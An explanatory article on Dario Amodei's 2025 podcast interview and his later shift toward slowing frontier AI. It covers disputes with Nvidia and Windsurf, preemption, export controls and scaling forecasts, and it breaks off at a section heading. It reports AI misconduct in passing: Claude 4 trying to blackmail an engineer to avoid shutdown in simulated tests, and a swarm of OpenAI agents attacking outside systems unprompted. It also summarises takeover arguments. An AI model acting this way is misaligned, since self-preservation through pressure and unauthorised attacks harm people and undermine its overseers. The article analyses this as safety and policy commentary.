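# Dario Amodei's July 2025 interview on the Big Technology Podcast

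## The interview and the disputes behind it

Dario Amodei is the chief executive and a co-founder of Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude AI models. On 30 July 2025 the technology journalist Alex Kantrowitz released an hour-long interview with him on the Big Technology Podcast, recorded in a studio at Anthropic's headquarters. They discussed how fast AI is improving, whether selling it is a sound business, and why Amodei left OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. They also talked about why he objects to the word "doomer", a pejorative for someone who expects AI to lead to catastrophe.

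Kantrowitz also wrote a profile of Amodei, which his newsletter, Big Technology (2025), published the day before the episode. The profile draws on more than two dozen interviews with Amodei and his friends, colleagues and competitors. The full transcript of the episode comes from a third party, The Singju Post (2025), and its wording of some quotations differs slightly from the profile's.

Amodei was about 42 at the time and had come to AI from science. He went to Princeton for theoretical physics, moved to biology after his father's death, studied the retina, and then searched proteins for signs of spreading cancer at Stanford. In November 2014 he joined an AI team at Baidu, the Chinese search company. He then spent ten months at Google, joined OpenAI in 2016, led its GPT-3 project, and left in December 2020 with a handful of colleagues to start Anthropic. By July 2025 investors valued Anthropic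 at $61 billion. It had more than 1,000 employees and had raised nearly $20 billion, including $8 billion from Amazon and $3 billion from Google. It was on course to lose about $3 billion that year.

### Scaling, training and alignment

Kantrowitz began by listing Amodei's recent quarrels and asking, "What's gotten into you?" Amodei replied that he wanted to say what he believed "more forcefully, more publicly" because AI systems were getting close to being powerful. Understanding that answer requires some idea of why he expects powerful systems soon.

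His expectation rests on the scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve predictably as developers increase their size, data and computing power. At Baidu, Amodei and his colleagues saw this in speech recognition, where bigger models performed better along what he calls "very smooth trends". OpenAI then applied the same approach to language. According to Big Technology, GPT-2 was effectively the first GPT model made ten times bigger, and GPT-3 was a further hundredfold increase. Despite their name, the scaling laws are a pattern in past results, and no theory guarantees that the next increase in scale will improve models as much as the last one did.

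Developers now scale up two stages of training. During pre-training, a model learns from a vast amount of text, mostly from the internet. During reinforcement learning, which comes second, the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards good results. Amodei told Kantrowitz that reinforcement learning had so far brought more progress in mathematics and coding than in subjective tasks, a gap he considered temporary.

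Amodei also relies on the term "alignment", which means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. Two months earlier, Anthropic had published an example of alignment failing in simulated tests, where Claude 4 repeatedly tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown. If capability grows as predicted and alignment does not keep pace, such failures matter more each year. This reasoning is behind most of the public positions that Kantrowitz asked about.

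### Four quarrels

The best known of these positions was Amodei's forecast, made to the news site Axios, that AI could eliminate about half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. He had also urged lawmakers to prepare.

Anthropic's dispute with Windsurf was commercial. Windsurf made an AI coding tool that used Claude and other models, and in spring 2025 news emerged that OpenAI planned to buy the company for $3 billion. Anthropic then withdrew almost all of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude 3.x models with less than a week's notice, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said it "would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", and also cited a shortage of computing power. Windsurf said it had always been willing to pay for the capacity, and warned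 that such conduct would harm other companies too. It had some reason to be suspicious, since its product competed with Anthropic's Claude Code.

OpenAI's planned purchase of Windsurf, the cause of that dispute, had collapsed by the time of the interview. *OpenAI’s $3 billion deal with AI coding startup Windsurf collapses* (Garfinkle, 2025) reported that Google had licensed Windsurf's technology instead. Another AI coding company, Cognition, bought what remained of Windsurf three days later and promised that it would again have "full access to the latest Claude models" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The quick restoration of access supports Kaplan's main explanation, that Anthropic objected to OpenAI as the owner. Amodei did not mention the dispute in his reply to Kantrowitz's opening question.

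The third dispute was about regulation. In June 2025 the Senate was considering a Republican provision that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. In a New York Times essay, Amodei called it "far too blunt an instrument". The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* reported the remark. He granted that a patchwork of state laws could be a burden and could weaken the United States against China. But he objected that the provision removed state rules without replacing them with national ones, at a time when AI might change the world within two years. He proposed a federal transparency standard that would require developers to publish how they test their models and how they plan to address the risks they find. He added that such a standard could supersede the state laws if Congress adopted it.

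The Senate struck out the provision by 99 votes to 1, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. The idea returned in other forms in 2026. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered a bipartisan House draft that would override state laws for three years. In September, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a Senate draft that would also override state laws, but would place a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. In 2025 Amodei objected to pre-emption without federal rules to replace the state laws, so his objection does not fully apply to the Senate draft, which would go well beyond the transparency rules he had asked for.

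The last dispute was over export controls, the government rules that limit which advanced AI chips American companies may sell to China. Amodei supports them, and Lichtenberg's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (2025) includes a statement from Anthropic that they help secure America's lead in AI infrastructure. Nvidia, the leading designer of those chips, loses sales because of the controls, and in July 2025 it had just won a rollback of some that Amodei favoured.

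Washington has since tightened the export controls again. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, describes a rule of 16 November 2026 that requires a licence for AI chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and stops China from renting large quantities of chips it is not allowed to buy. McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who favours strong controls, also expects Congress to pass the AI Overwatch Act by the end of the year. The act would keep Nvidia's Blackwell chips restricted for at least 18 months. A scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that allegedly diverted Nvidia chips to China, prompted much of this. Policy has moved towards Amodei's position, partly because the controls he was defending in 2025 appear to have let some chips through to China.

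### Jensen Huang's charge

The immediate prompt for the best-known attack on Amodei by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was a question about the jobs forecast at a press briefing at the VivaTech trade show in Paris in June 2025, as Nolan reported in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything* (2025). The profile places the attack after Amodei's call for export controls, which gave Huang a commercial reason to oppose him. Huang said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says. As he understood Amodei's beliefs, "AI is so scary that only they should do it", it costs so much that nobody else should try, and it is powerful enough to put everyone out of work, which "explains why they should be the only company building it". Huang said companies that want AI to be safe should develop it where others can see, and not "do it in a dark room and tell me it's safe".

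Anthropic replied at the time that Amodei "has never claimed that 'only Anthropic' can build safe and powerful AI", and pointed to the transparency standard, which would apply to Anthropic as well. Seven weeks later, Kantrowitz paraphrased Huang's criticism to Amodei as the claim that Amodei thinks he alone can build AI safely and so wants to control the whole industry. "That's the most outrageous lie I've ever heard," Amodei said, and he called it a "bad faith distortion". Kantrowitz apologised in case he had got Huang's words wrong, and Amodei assured him that they were right. The paraphrase was looser than what Huang had said in Paris, but The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer and his OpenAI departure* printed it in quotation marks as Huang's accusation.

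The charge fails if taken literally. Huang quoted nothing in which Amodei claims a monopoly on building AI, and someone who thought there should be only one AI developer would have little reason to want a national standard for them. But a company can gain more than its rivals from rules that apply to everyone, and Nvidia's spokesperson turned to that accusation when Kantrowitz asked the company for a response. "Lobbying for regulatory capture against open source will only stifle innovation," the spokesperson said, adding that it would make AI less safe and less democratic. Regulatory capture means bending regulation to suit the companies under it, and open source here refers to models that anyone may download and run. The spokesperson named no rule that would have this effect. Both companies also have an obvious interest in the dispute, Nvidia because more companies building AI means more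 customers for its chips, and Anthropic because its Chinese competitors need those chips.

OpenAI's spokesperson made a similar point more sharply, saying that AI should benefit everyone, "not just those who say it's too risky for anyone but themselves". The spokesperson added that OpenAI's decisions on partnerships, model releases and funding had become standard across the industry, "including at Anthropic". When Amodei worked at OpenAI, some people there had already seen his concern with safety as a way to take control of the company.

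Huang's remark about the dark room concerns Anthropic's conduct and can be checked. Anthropic publishes much of its safety research, including embarrassing results such as the blackmail tests. But it has withheld its models' core technical details since its founding, and when Kantrowitz asked why Claude was so good at writing code, Amodei said that the company does not discuss it externally.

Huang remains central to the chip dispute. He stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026 and returned on 23 November, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia's board made a U-turn on Jensen Huang* (2026). CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* (2026) describes a weekend of strategizing by Trump administration officials before his return. On 3 December he told the Senate Banking Committee that he had probably become aware around 2025 that some Nvidia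 chips were possibly being smuggled into China.

### The race to the top

Amodei defended himself against Huang by saying that he wants competitors to copy Anthropic. In what he calls a race to the bottom, companies compete to release products as fast as they can, and it does not matter who wins, because the winner's unsafe system harms everybody. He told Kantrowitz that "everyone wins" in a race to the top, where one company adopts a safety practice, publishes it and encourages the rest to follow.

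His main example was the responsible scaling policy, a company's published rules tying its safeguards to the dangerous abilities of its models. If tests show that a model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon, the rules call for stronger security and tighter limits on use. Amodei said that Anthropic published the first such policy and did not scold companies that lacked one. He said it emerged over the following months that people inside other companies had been trying to get similar policies adopted, and that Anthropic's example "gave those people permission" to press the case with their bosses. As Amodei said, this influence depends on Anthropic being a serious competitor, since executives have little reason to care what a marginal company does. That is part of his case for building frontier models, the most capable in existence.

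Rivals did follow Anthropic, which published its policy in September 2023. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Big Technology likewise credits Anthropic's policy with inspiring its peers. It is harder to say how much of this was Anthropic's doing. The British government was asking leading AI companies for their safety policies in the autumn of 2023, ahead of its summit at Bletchley Park, and Amodei didn't name anyone at a rival company who had used Anthropic's example in the way he described.

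Companies have found it harder to keep these commitments than to copy them. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it said so publicly and judged that the change would not meaningfully raise the risk of severe harm. Anthropic went further in February 2026, when the third version of its policy dropped the promise to hold back more dangerous models until adequate safeguards were ready and relied more on published safety goals and regular risk reports. Anthropic argued that pausing alone would do little good while its competitors carried on. That may well be true, but it is hard to reconcile with the race to the top, in which the careful company is supposed to change what its competitors do.

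## Why Amodei rejects the word "doomer", and when he would slow AI down

Late in the interview Kantrowitz asked about Amodei's father, Riccardo, a leathersmith who died in 2006 after many years with a rare illness. Amodei said that within three or four years of his father's death, the cure rate for the illness rose from 50% to roughly 95%. Whoever found the cure saved many people, he said, and could have saved more by finding it a few years earlier. Jade Wang, who dated Amodei in the early 2010s, told Big Technology that the improvement was the difference between his father "most likely dying and most likely living". His father's death led Amodei towards biology, and he later moved to AI because biological problems seemed to him too complex for human researchers to solve alone.

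"I get very angry when people call me a doomer," Amodei told Kantrowitz. He argued that he understands the harm delay can do because his father died as a result of a delay in medical research. He expects AI to speed up medicine enormously, so his warnings about AI don't come from a wish to hold it back. He pointed to "Machines of Loving Grace", his 2024 essay on how AI could improve billions of lives. He said of the people on Twitter who cheer for faster AI, "I don't think they have a humanistic sense of the benefit".

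This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Amodei doesn't care about the benefits of AI, but it is weaker evidence that his policies would not slow AI down. A person can know exactly what a delay would sacrifice and still choose it if the alternative looks worse, as Amodei himself did less than fourteen months later.

### Two meanings of "doomer"

Amodei used "doomer" in two ways. When he complained about people who say "This guy's a doomer, he wants to slow things down", the word meant someone who wants AI development to slow down. A few minutes later he said that real doomers exist, and described them as people who claim to know that AI can't be built safely. These beliefs are different, since many people who want a slowdown want it because they think safety research will succeed if it has more time.

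Amodei sharply criticized people who claim to know that safe AI is impossible. He said he had looked at their arguments and called them "a bunch of gobbledygook". He accepted that AI carries dangers, "including dangers to humanity as a whole", but said the idea that anyone could logically prove AI can't be made safe "seems like nonsense to me". He called this position "intellectually and morally unserious".

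He then used the same phrase about the other side. He said people "sitting on $20 trillion of capital" were arguing that nobody should regulate AI for ten years, and that anyone worried about safety just wanted to control the technology. He presented himself as having much less money at stake than they had, but Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 has weakened that contrast.

Amodei used the word more broadly in *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 essay on the risks of AI. He applied "doomerism" to the belief that doom is inevitable and also to thinking about AI risk "in a quasi-religious way". He wrote that some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, and that they called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. He blamed them for a political backlash against AI safety.

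### Do the pessimists claim a proof?

The best-known pessimists are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, came out in September 2025, about seven weeks after the interview, but Yudkowsky had been making its main arguments for years.

Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers until it does well on its tasks, not by writing aims into it. Many different aims could produce the same good performance, so Yudkowsky and Soares expect a model to end up with aims that nobody chose. They expect these aims to match the developers' wishes during training but diverge from them once the model has more options. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources and no interference, so they conclude that an AI far more capable than people would take control, and that humanity would not survive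 to learn from the mistake.

Their conclusion covers only AI built with anything like present methods and understanding. They think people could solve the problem in principle, and they want an international halt because they believe nobody is close to solving it. They do not claim to have logically proved that safe AI is impossible, so Amodei's "gobbledygook" remark misdescribes them. He has a better case against their confidence, since the book's title allows no exceptions and the argument depends on predictions about systems nobody has built yet.

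Amodei made that better case in January. He set out a version of the pessimists' argument in which a model trained on many kinds of task learns that gaining power helps with nearly all of them, then applies the lesson to the real world. He objected that people mistake this "vague conceptual argument" for proof. He thought it relied on a hidden assumption that models pursue a single narrow goal with complete focus. He wrote that Anthropic's researchers had found models to be messier than this. Models pick up a wide range of humanlike characters from the text they learn from, and later training mostly selects among them.

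Amodei did accept a more moderate version of the worry, which is that models are unpredictable, some of their odd behaviours will be persistent and coherent, and some of those will be destructive. A model might, for example, absorb the idea of rebellion from science fiction. He thought this made catastrophe a real possibility, whether or not anyone could show it was likely.

Some readers thought he had still not answered the pessimists' argument. In *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, one reply objected to the phrase "hidden assumption" because the claim is "actually a carefully argued conclusion". Another objection was that complicated goals offer little protection, since an AI could want many things and still pursue them ruthlessly. Experiments on models can help settle the remaining disagreement, which is about what training produces.

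### Tested steps or a roll of the dice

In his last question, Kantrowitz asked whether Amodei's desire to have an impact might lead him to speed up AI while discounting the possibility that nobody can control it. Amodei began by listing the powerful people who had attacked him for his warnings. Kantrowitz pressed him: "you're still assuming that we can control it."

Amodei said he saw "absolutely no evidence" that control was impossible. He also rejected the idea that developers accept a 5% or 10% chance of disaster and then roll the dice. He called AI development "a multi-step game" in which a company builds a somewhat more powerful model, tests it more intensively than the last one, and works on the problems it finds before going further. If safety work falls behind, Amodei speaks up more loudly and takes more drastic action. On this view, the chance of disaster depends on what developers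 do at each step. He made the same point in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), rejecting the image of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of catastrophe.

Testing is the weak point of this approach. Amodei wrote in January that a model could develop a dangerous tendency in training that doesn't appear in tests, because models behave differently in different circumstances. Developers also have to be willing to stop between steps, which is hard when competitors are close behind.

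Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, made a broader objection to the November essay. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he granted that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but complained that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The same complaint applies to the 2025 interview, where Amodei's evidence was that Anthropic had become better at controlling its models with each release. That is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about systems much more capable than the people testing them.

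### The condition for slowing down

Amodei said that if models became much more powerful without better alignment techniques, he would tell everyone, including China, to stop building them. He then said that if developers built models "a few years ahead" of the current ones while still relying on the methods of July 2025 to align and steer them, "I would definitely be advocating for us to slow down a lot." He doubted that China would listen, which was one reason he preferred export controls.

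For Amodei to favor slowing down, models had to become much more capable while the methods for controlling them did not improve. He gave no way to measure either, so it is hard to say when this condition is met. He hoped it never would be, and said he gave his warnings "so that we don't have to slow down" and can invest in safety instead.

Amodei thought a company would achieve little by slowing down alone. Its competitors would carry on, and so would America's geopolitical adversaries, for whom he said AI was "an existential fight for survival". He said there was "very little latitude", according to The Singju Post's transcript. This argument is strongest for a company in the middle of the field. If the leading company slowed down, it might delay the world's most advanced AI by a few months, until the runner-up built it.

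### From January to September 2026

In the January 2026 essay in which he criticised doomerism, Amodei still thought it was too early for strong measures. He saw "a decent chance" that much more significant action would eventually be necessary, but he wanted stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger first, and only limited rules until then. He considered stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, untenable because authoritarian countries would keep going. But he thought denying them chips might give democracies room to build a little more carefully.

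Over the summer Anthropic began to argue that the world should at least have the option of slowing AI down. In June it published research on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. Amodei also worried that politics moves too slowly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

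In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Amodei signed the statement and that Anthropic endorsed it, saying its own June research pointed to the same need.

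By September some people inside the companies wanted more than the option to slow down. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. In *Pacing consensus*, Sloan (2026) quoted this as a sign that the industry was coming to agree on a slowdown. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, a former employer, of "gambling with our lives". In *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, Mok (2026) treats the resignation as the start of that month's public argument over AI safety.

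### "We must slow the pace"

Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in which he wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He again mentioned his father, and added that he himself had survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago.

He gave two reasons for the change. First, AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to help build its successors, and he feared that this could outrun developers' ability to understand and control it. Second, he was alarmed that earlier in the year a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked outside computer systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, without anyone asking them to. The damage was small, but Amodei thought that a more capable swarm, just as badly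 aligned, could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that in six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He wrote that milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

In January Amodei criticised the pessimists for assuming that AI would be single-minded. In September he wrote that the swarm of agents had acted as a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group's success. That behaviour fits the pessimists' expectations better than his own account of models as a messy mixture of humanlike characters. However, one incident can't show that training usually produces such behaviour, and Amodei did not suggest that the agents wanted power for its own sake.

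Amodei proposed a three-step plan. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to its work so that they could check whether it was keeping its safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic immediately committed to this. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify that everyone was complying. The steps need not happen strictly in that order.

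By pacing he meant that companies should take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outsiders should confirm that they had, without training being halted. He had not wanted this earlier because, he wrote, when campaigners called for a pause in 2023, models were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers, and studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in instructive ways, and he believed that spending an extra year or two studying them could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong.

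### Support and suspicion

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development and said that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators access. Elon Musk, whose company rents data centre capacity to Anthropic, wrote, "Dario is right." Berkowitz (2026) reported both replies in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. Stephanie Chan, who signed the July statement, commented that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already publicly supported having the ability to slow down.

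The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya saw self-interest in the plan. He wrote that Amodei was making the case "to stop open source" and to concentrate power with Anthropic. Amodei's summary of the three steps does not mention open models, so the first charge is a guess about where the plan would lead. The second is better supported. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and the leading company would keep its lead if every company slowed down together.

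Dave Karpf, a critic of technology executives' manifestos, thought Anthropic was one of those companies. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. He also questioned whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Amodei's plan partly answers this, since it gives governments a role and his staff called for a law that could block unsafe models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Downes (2026) had a more practical doubt about whether the proposed measures would address the danger Amodei described. Evaluators inside a company can report that it is moving too fast, but they need someone with the power to make it slow down.

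### What Anthropic did next

In his November essay, Amodei proposed legislation that would supply some of that power. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, undergo tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to stop recursive self-improvement from running without human guidance, and would control the pace of frontier AI development more generally. He wanted any federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas. In 2025 he had been willing to let a federal transparency standard supersede state laws, so he had moved towards stricter regulation here too.

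Anthropic also slowed down a little on its own. It delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its alignment work and to protect the model's weights, the numbers needed to copy it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that no security incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" given that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait before it uses any new frontier-advancing model for research on making later models more capable.

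He still opposed a full stop. He wrote that pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build it first, its benefits are great, and he believed developers could make it safe. If Anthropic ever stopped believing that, he added, "we would stop". *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that in December he said he would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China.

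### A condition met, or a change of mind?

Taken literally, Amodei's 2025 condition had not come true by September 2026, because less than fourteen months had passed and he did not claim that alignment research had stood still. But "a few years ahead" can refer to the models' capabilities, and he believed that progress had sped up sharply. He had also told Kantrowitz that he worried more generally that efforts to manage the risks might be falling behind the technology. In September he concluded that they were, and called for a slowdown, as he had said he would.

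There is also good evidence that he changed his mind. In an April 2025 essay, he compared AI to a bus that people can steer but can't stop. In January 2026 he still considered a substantial slowdown untenable, but by September he was asking for one. The six-week delay also departs from his earlier view, since he had expected a slowdown by one company to achieve little.

The better reading is that Amodei was consistent about when AI should slow down but changed his mind about whether it could. He had some reason to change it, because by September 2026 more than a thousand people at frontier companies had asked for the means to control the pace of AI, and the head of OpenAI soon said he agreed with the call to slow down. Amodei could not cite such support in the 2025 interview.

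The change makes the word "doomer" harder for Amodei to reject, since it now fairly describes him if it means someone who wants to slow AI down. He still isn't one by his own definition, because he believes people can build AI safely, and his case for slowing down depends on that belief.

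## The forecast of exponential progress, and its effect on jobs

Amodei's warnings depend on how fast he expects AI to improve. He explained his reasons for this forecast near the start of Big Technology Podcast's *AI's Potential, OpenAI Rivalry, GenAI Business, Doomerism* (2025). He used "the exponential" to mean the pattern behind the scaling laws, in which more computing power, more data and new kinds of training produce a better model every few months, and he saw nothing that would block it.

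Amodei thinks people misjudge exponential growth. In his example, something that doubles every six months is only one-sixteenth of the way to a target two years before reaching it, because four doublings remain. One year before, it is a quarter of the way there. In general, a quantity with doubling time d is at 2^(−t/d) of its target when time t remains. Most of the visible change comes at the end, so a technology can look unimportant shortly before it transforms the economy.

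The arithmetic is right, but it applies only if the growth continues. A process that is about to level off can look the same at one-sixteenth. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 research on recursive self-improvement, acknowledged that its exponential curves may turn out to be S-curves, which rise steeply and then flatten. It considered this unlikely because no capability Anthropic could measure had started to level off.

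Amodei gave a 20% to 25% chance that models would stop improving at some point in the next two years, because data or computing power ran short or for reasons nobody understood. He said his warnings would then look "totally silly", and he was fine with that. He was less sure how quickly companies would adopt AI or when it would produce medical cures.

Amodei refused to say when AI would reach "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine that can do most of what people can do) or "superintelligence". He called both terms "totally meaningless" and said they sounded like marketing. His complaint is reasonable, since nobody can check a forecast of something undefined. Anthropic had its own term, "powerful AI", with a definition and a forecast date.

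### The evidence he gave

When Kantrowitz said that many people in the industry were seeing diminishing returns from scaling, Amodei spoke only about Anthropic. He listed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a revised version of it, 3.7 Sonnet, and the two Claude 4 models, and said each was substantially better at coding than the one before. Scores on SWE-bench had risen from about 3% to between 72% and 80% in about 18 months, depending on the method of measurement. He also cited Anthropic's revenue, which had been growing about tenfold a year.

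SWE-bench gives a model the code of a real open-source program and a real bug report. The model has to write a fix that passes the program's own tests. This is a better test than a programming puzzle, but someone has already found the problem, described it and written the tests that check the fix. Much of a programmer's work is deciding what to build. SWE-bench also can't show whether progress is exponential, because no score can exceed 100%. Models have since reached the top of its scale.

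A benchmark also doesn't measure whether people get more done. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, raised this with Amodei in February 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He cited a study in which experienced developers working on code they knew well felt faster with AI but were about 20% less productive. Amodei replied that the gains within Anthropic were "really unambiguous", because the company was under too much commercial pressure to fool itself. He put the overall speed-up from coding models at 15% to 20%, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier. By that estimate, the effect was barely noticeable around the time he spoke to Kantrowitz.

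### Learning on the job

Kantrowitz had already raised another of Patel's objections with Amodei in 2025. Models lack continual learning, the ability to keep gaining lasting skills after training, so "you're stuck with the abilities you get out of the box". A new employee may start out worse than a model but will usually improve for months.

Amodei first argued that AI's inability to absorb new information might not matter much, because AI could transform the economy anyway. He imagined ten million Nobel Prize-winning biologists who could never read a new textbook, and said they would still make many breakthroughs. This argument works well for scientific problems that many minds can attack from scratch, but less well for jobs that depend heavily on knowing one company and its customers.

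He then said that models do learn during a conversation. A model takes account of everything in its context window, the text it can consider at once, even though its weights stay the same. He saw no reason why a window could not hold 100 million words, roughly what a person hears in a lifetime, and said the difficulty was the cost of running such a model. He also suggested nested training loops, in which a model learns within each task while an outer loop carries lessons from one task to the next. He said reasoning had looked like a fundamental obstacle two years earlier but had turned out to need only reinforcement learning.

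In February Patel gave the example of a video editor who, after six months, has learned his tastes and his audience's. He said that context windows had grown quickly until about 2023 and then stayed roughly the same, and that people found models got worse when given very long texts. Amodei called this an engineering problem and saw "a good chance" that continual learning would arrive within a year or two. He also said that coding agents do well without it because they can read a whole codebase at once. Patel answered that a codebase already records much of what a newcomer needs to know, and that he didn't know how many other jobs have a similar record. If he is right, fast progress in coding is weak evidence that other white-collar work will see the same.

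### Scale or new ideas

Kantrowitz also mentioned Demis Hassabis, who thinks human-level AI might need a couple of new techniques. Amodei replied, "We're developing new techniques every day," and said that every new Claude model had improvements to its architecture, data and training methods. That doesn't quite answer Hassabis, who could accept all these improvements and still think a big idea was missing.

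Amodei answered more fully in the Patel interview, where he stood by "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", a document he wrote in 2017. It argues that clever techniques matter little compared with a few basic factors. The main ones are computing power, the quantity and breadth of the data, the length of training, and a training goal that keeps working at any scale, such as predicting text or earning rewards in reinforcement learning.

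The record since 2024 gives some support to both Amodei and Hassabis. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear speed-up that seemed to coincide with the first reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Amodei sees this training as the same recipe with a second goal added, but someone who agrees with Hassabis could just as well call it one of the new techniques.

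### "Near the end of the exponential"

The title of the February interview refers to Amodei's statement that "we are near the end of the exponential". He meant that AI was close to the level he had been predicting, which he calls "a country of geniuses in a data center", not that progress was running out. He was surprised that so few people outside the field had noticed how close AI was.

He was 90% sure that AI would reach this level within ten years. About half of his remaining doubt came from possible disasters, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroyed its chip factories. The other half came from tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He also had a hunch that it would take only one to three years, which he called "more like a 50/50 thing".

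### What the measurements show

The best-known test of the forecast comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people on the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the time people need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

Progress on this measure was already faster than in Amodei's example when he gave it. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at around 135 days that year, down from 185 in 2024. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative because a new Claude model had already reached about 12 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities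 (again)*).

In June 2026 Anthropic put the doubling time at roughly four months, and cited METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours. At that rate, something two years from its target would be at one sixty-fourth of it. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Amodei's two-year window for a possible stall runs until July 2027, but progress sped up in its first sixteen months.

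METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are doubling is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, using more realistic uncertainty about how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the time horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal multiples of time also don't mean equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) calculated that going from three minutes to thirty is much easier for AI than going from thirty minutes to five hours.

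The forecast is more doubtful for work that is hard to check. Amodei told Kantrowitz that slower progress on subjective tasks was "very much a temporary obstacle". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR had models design new AI evaluations in its November tests, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. The obstacle has lasted at least sixteen months since the interview, though it is shrinking.

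Companies' own data point to a similar gap. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's benchmark with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. For the length of tasks that models finish 80% of the time, the estimates were 33 times what OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times Google's figure. So progress is exponential on tasks a computer can mark, but the trend greatly overstates what models can do in everyday work.

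### How much code Claude writes

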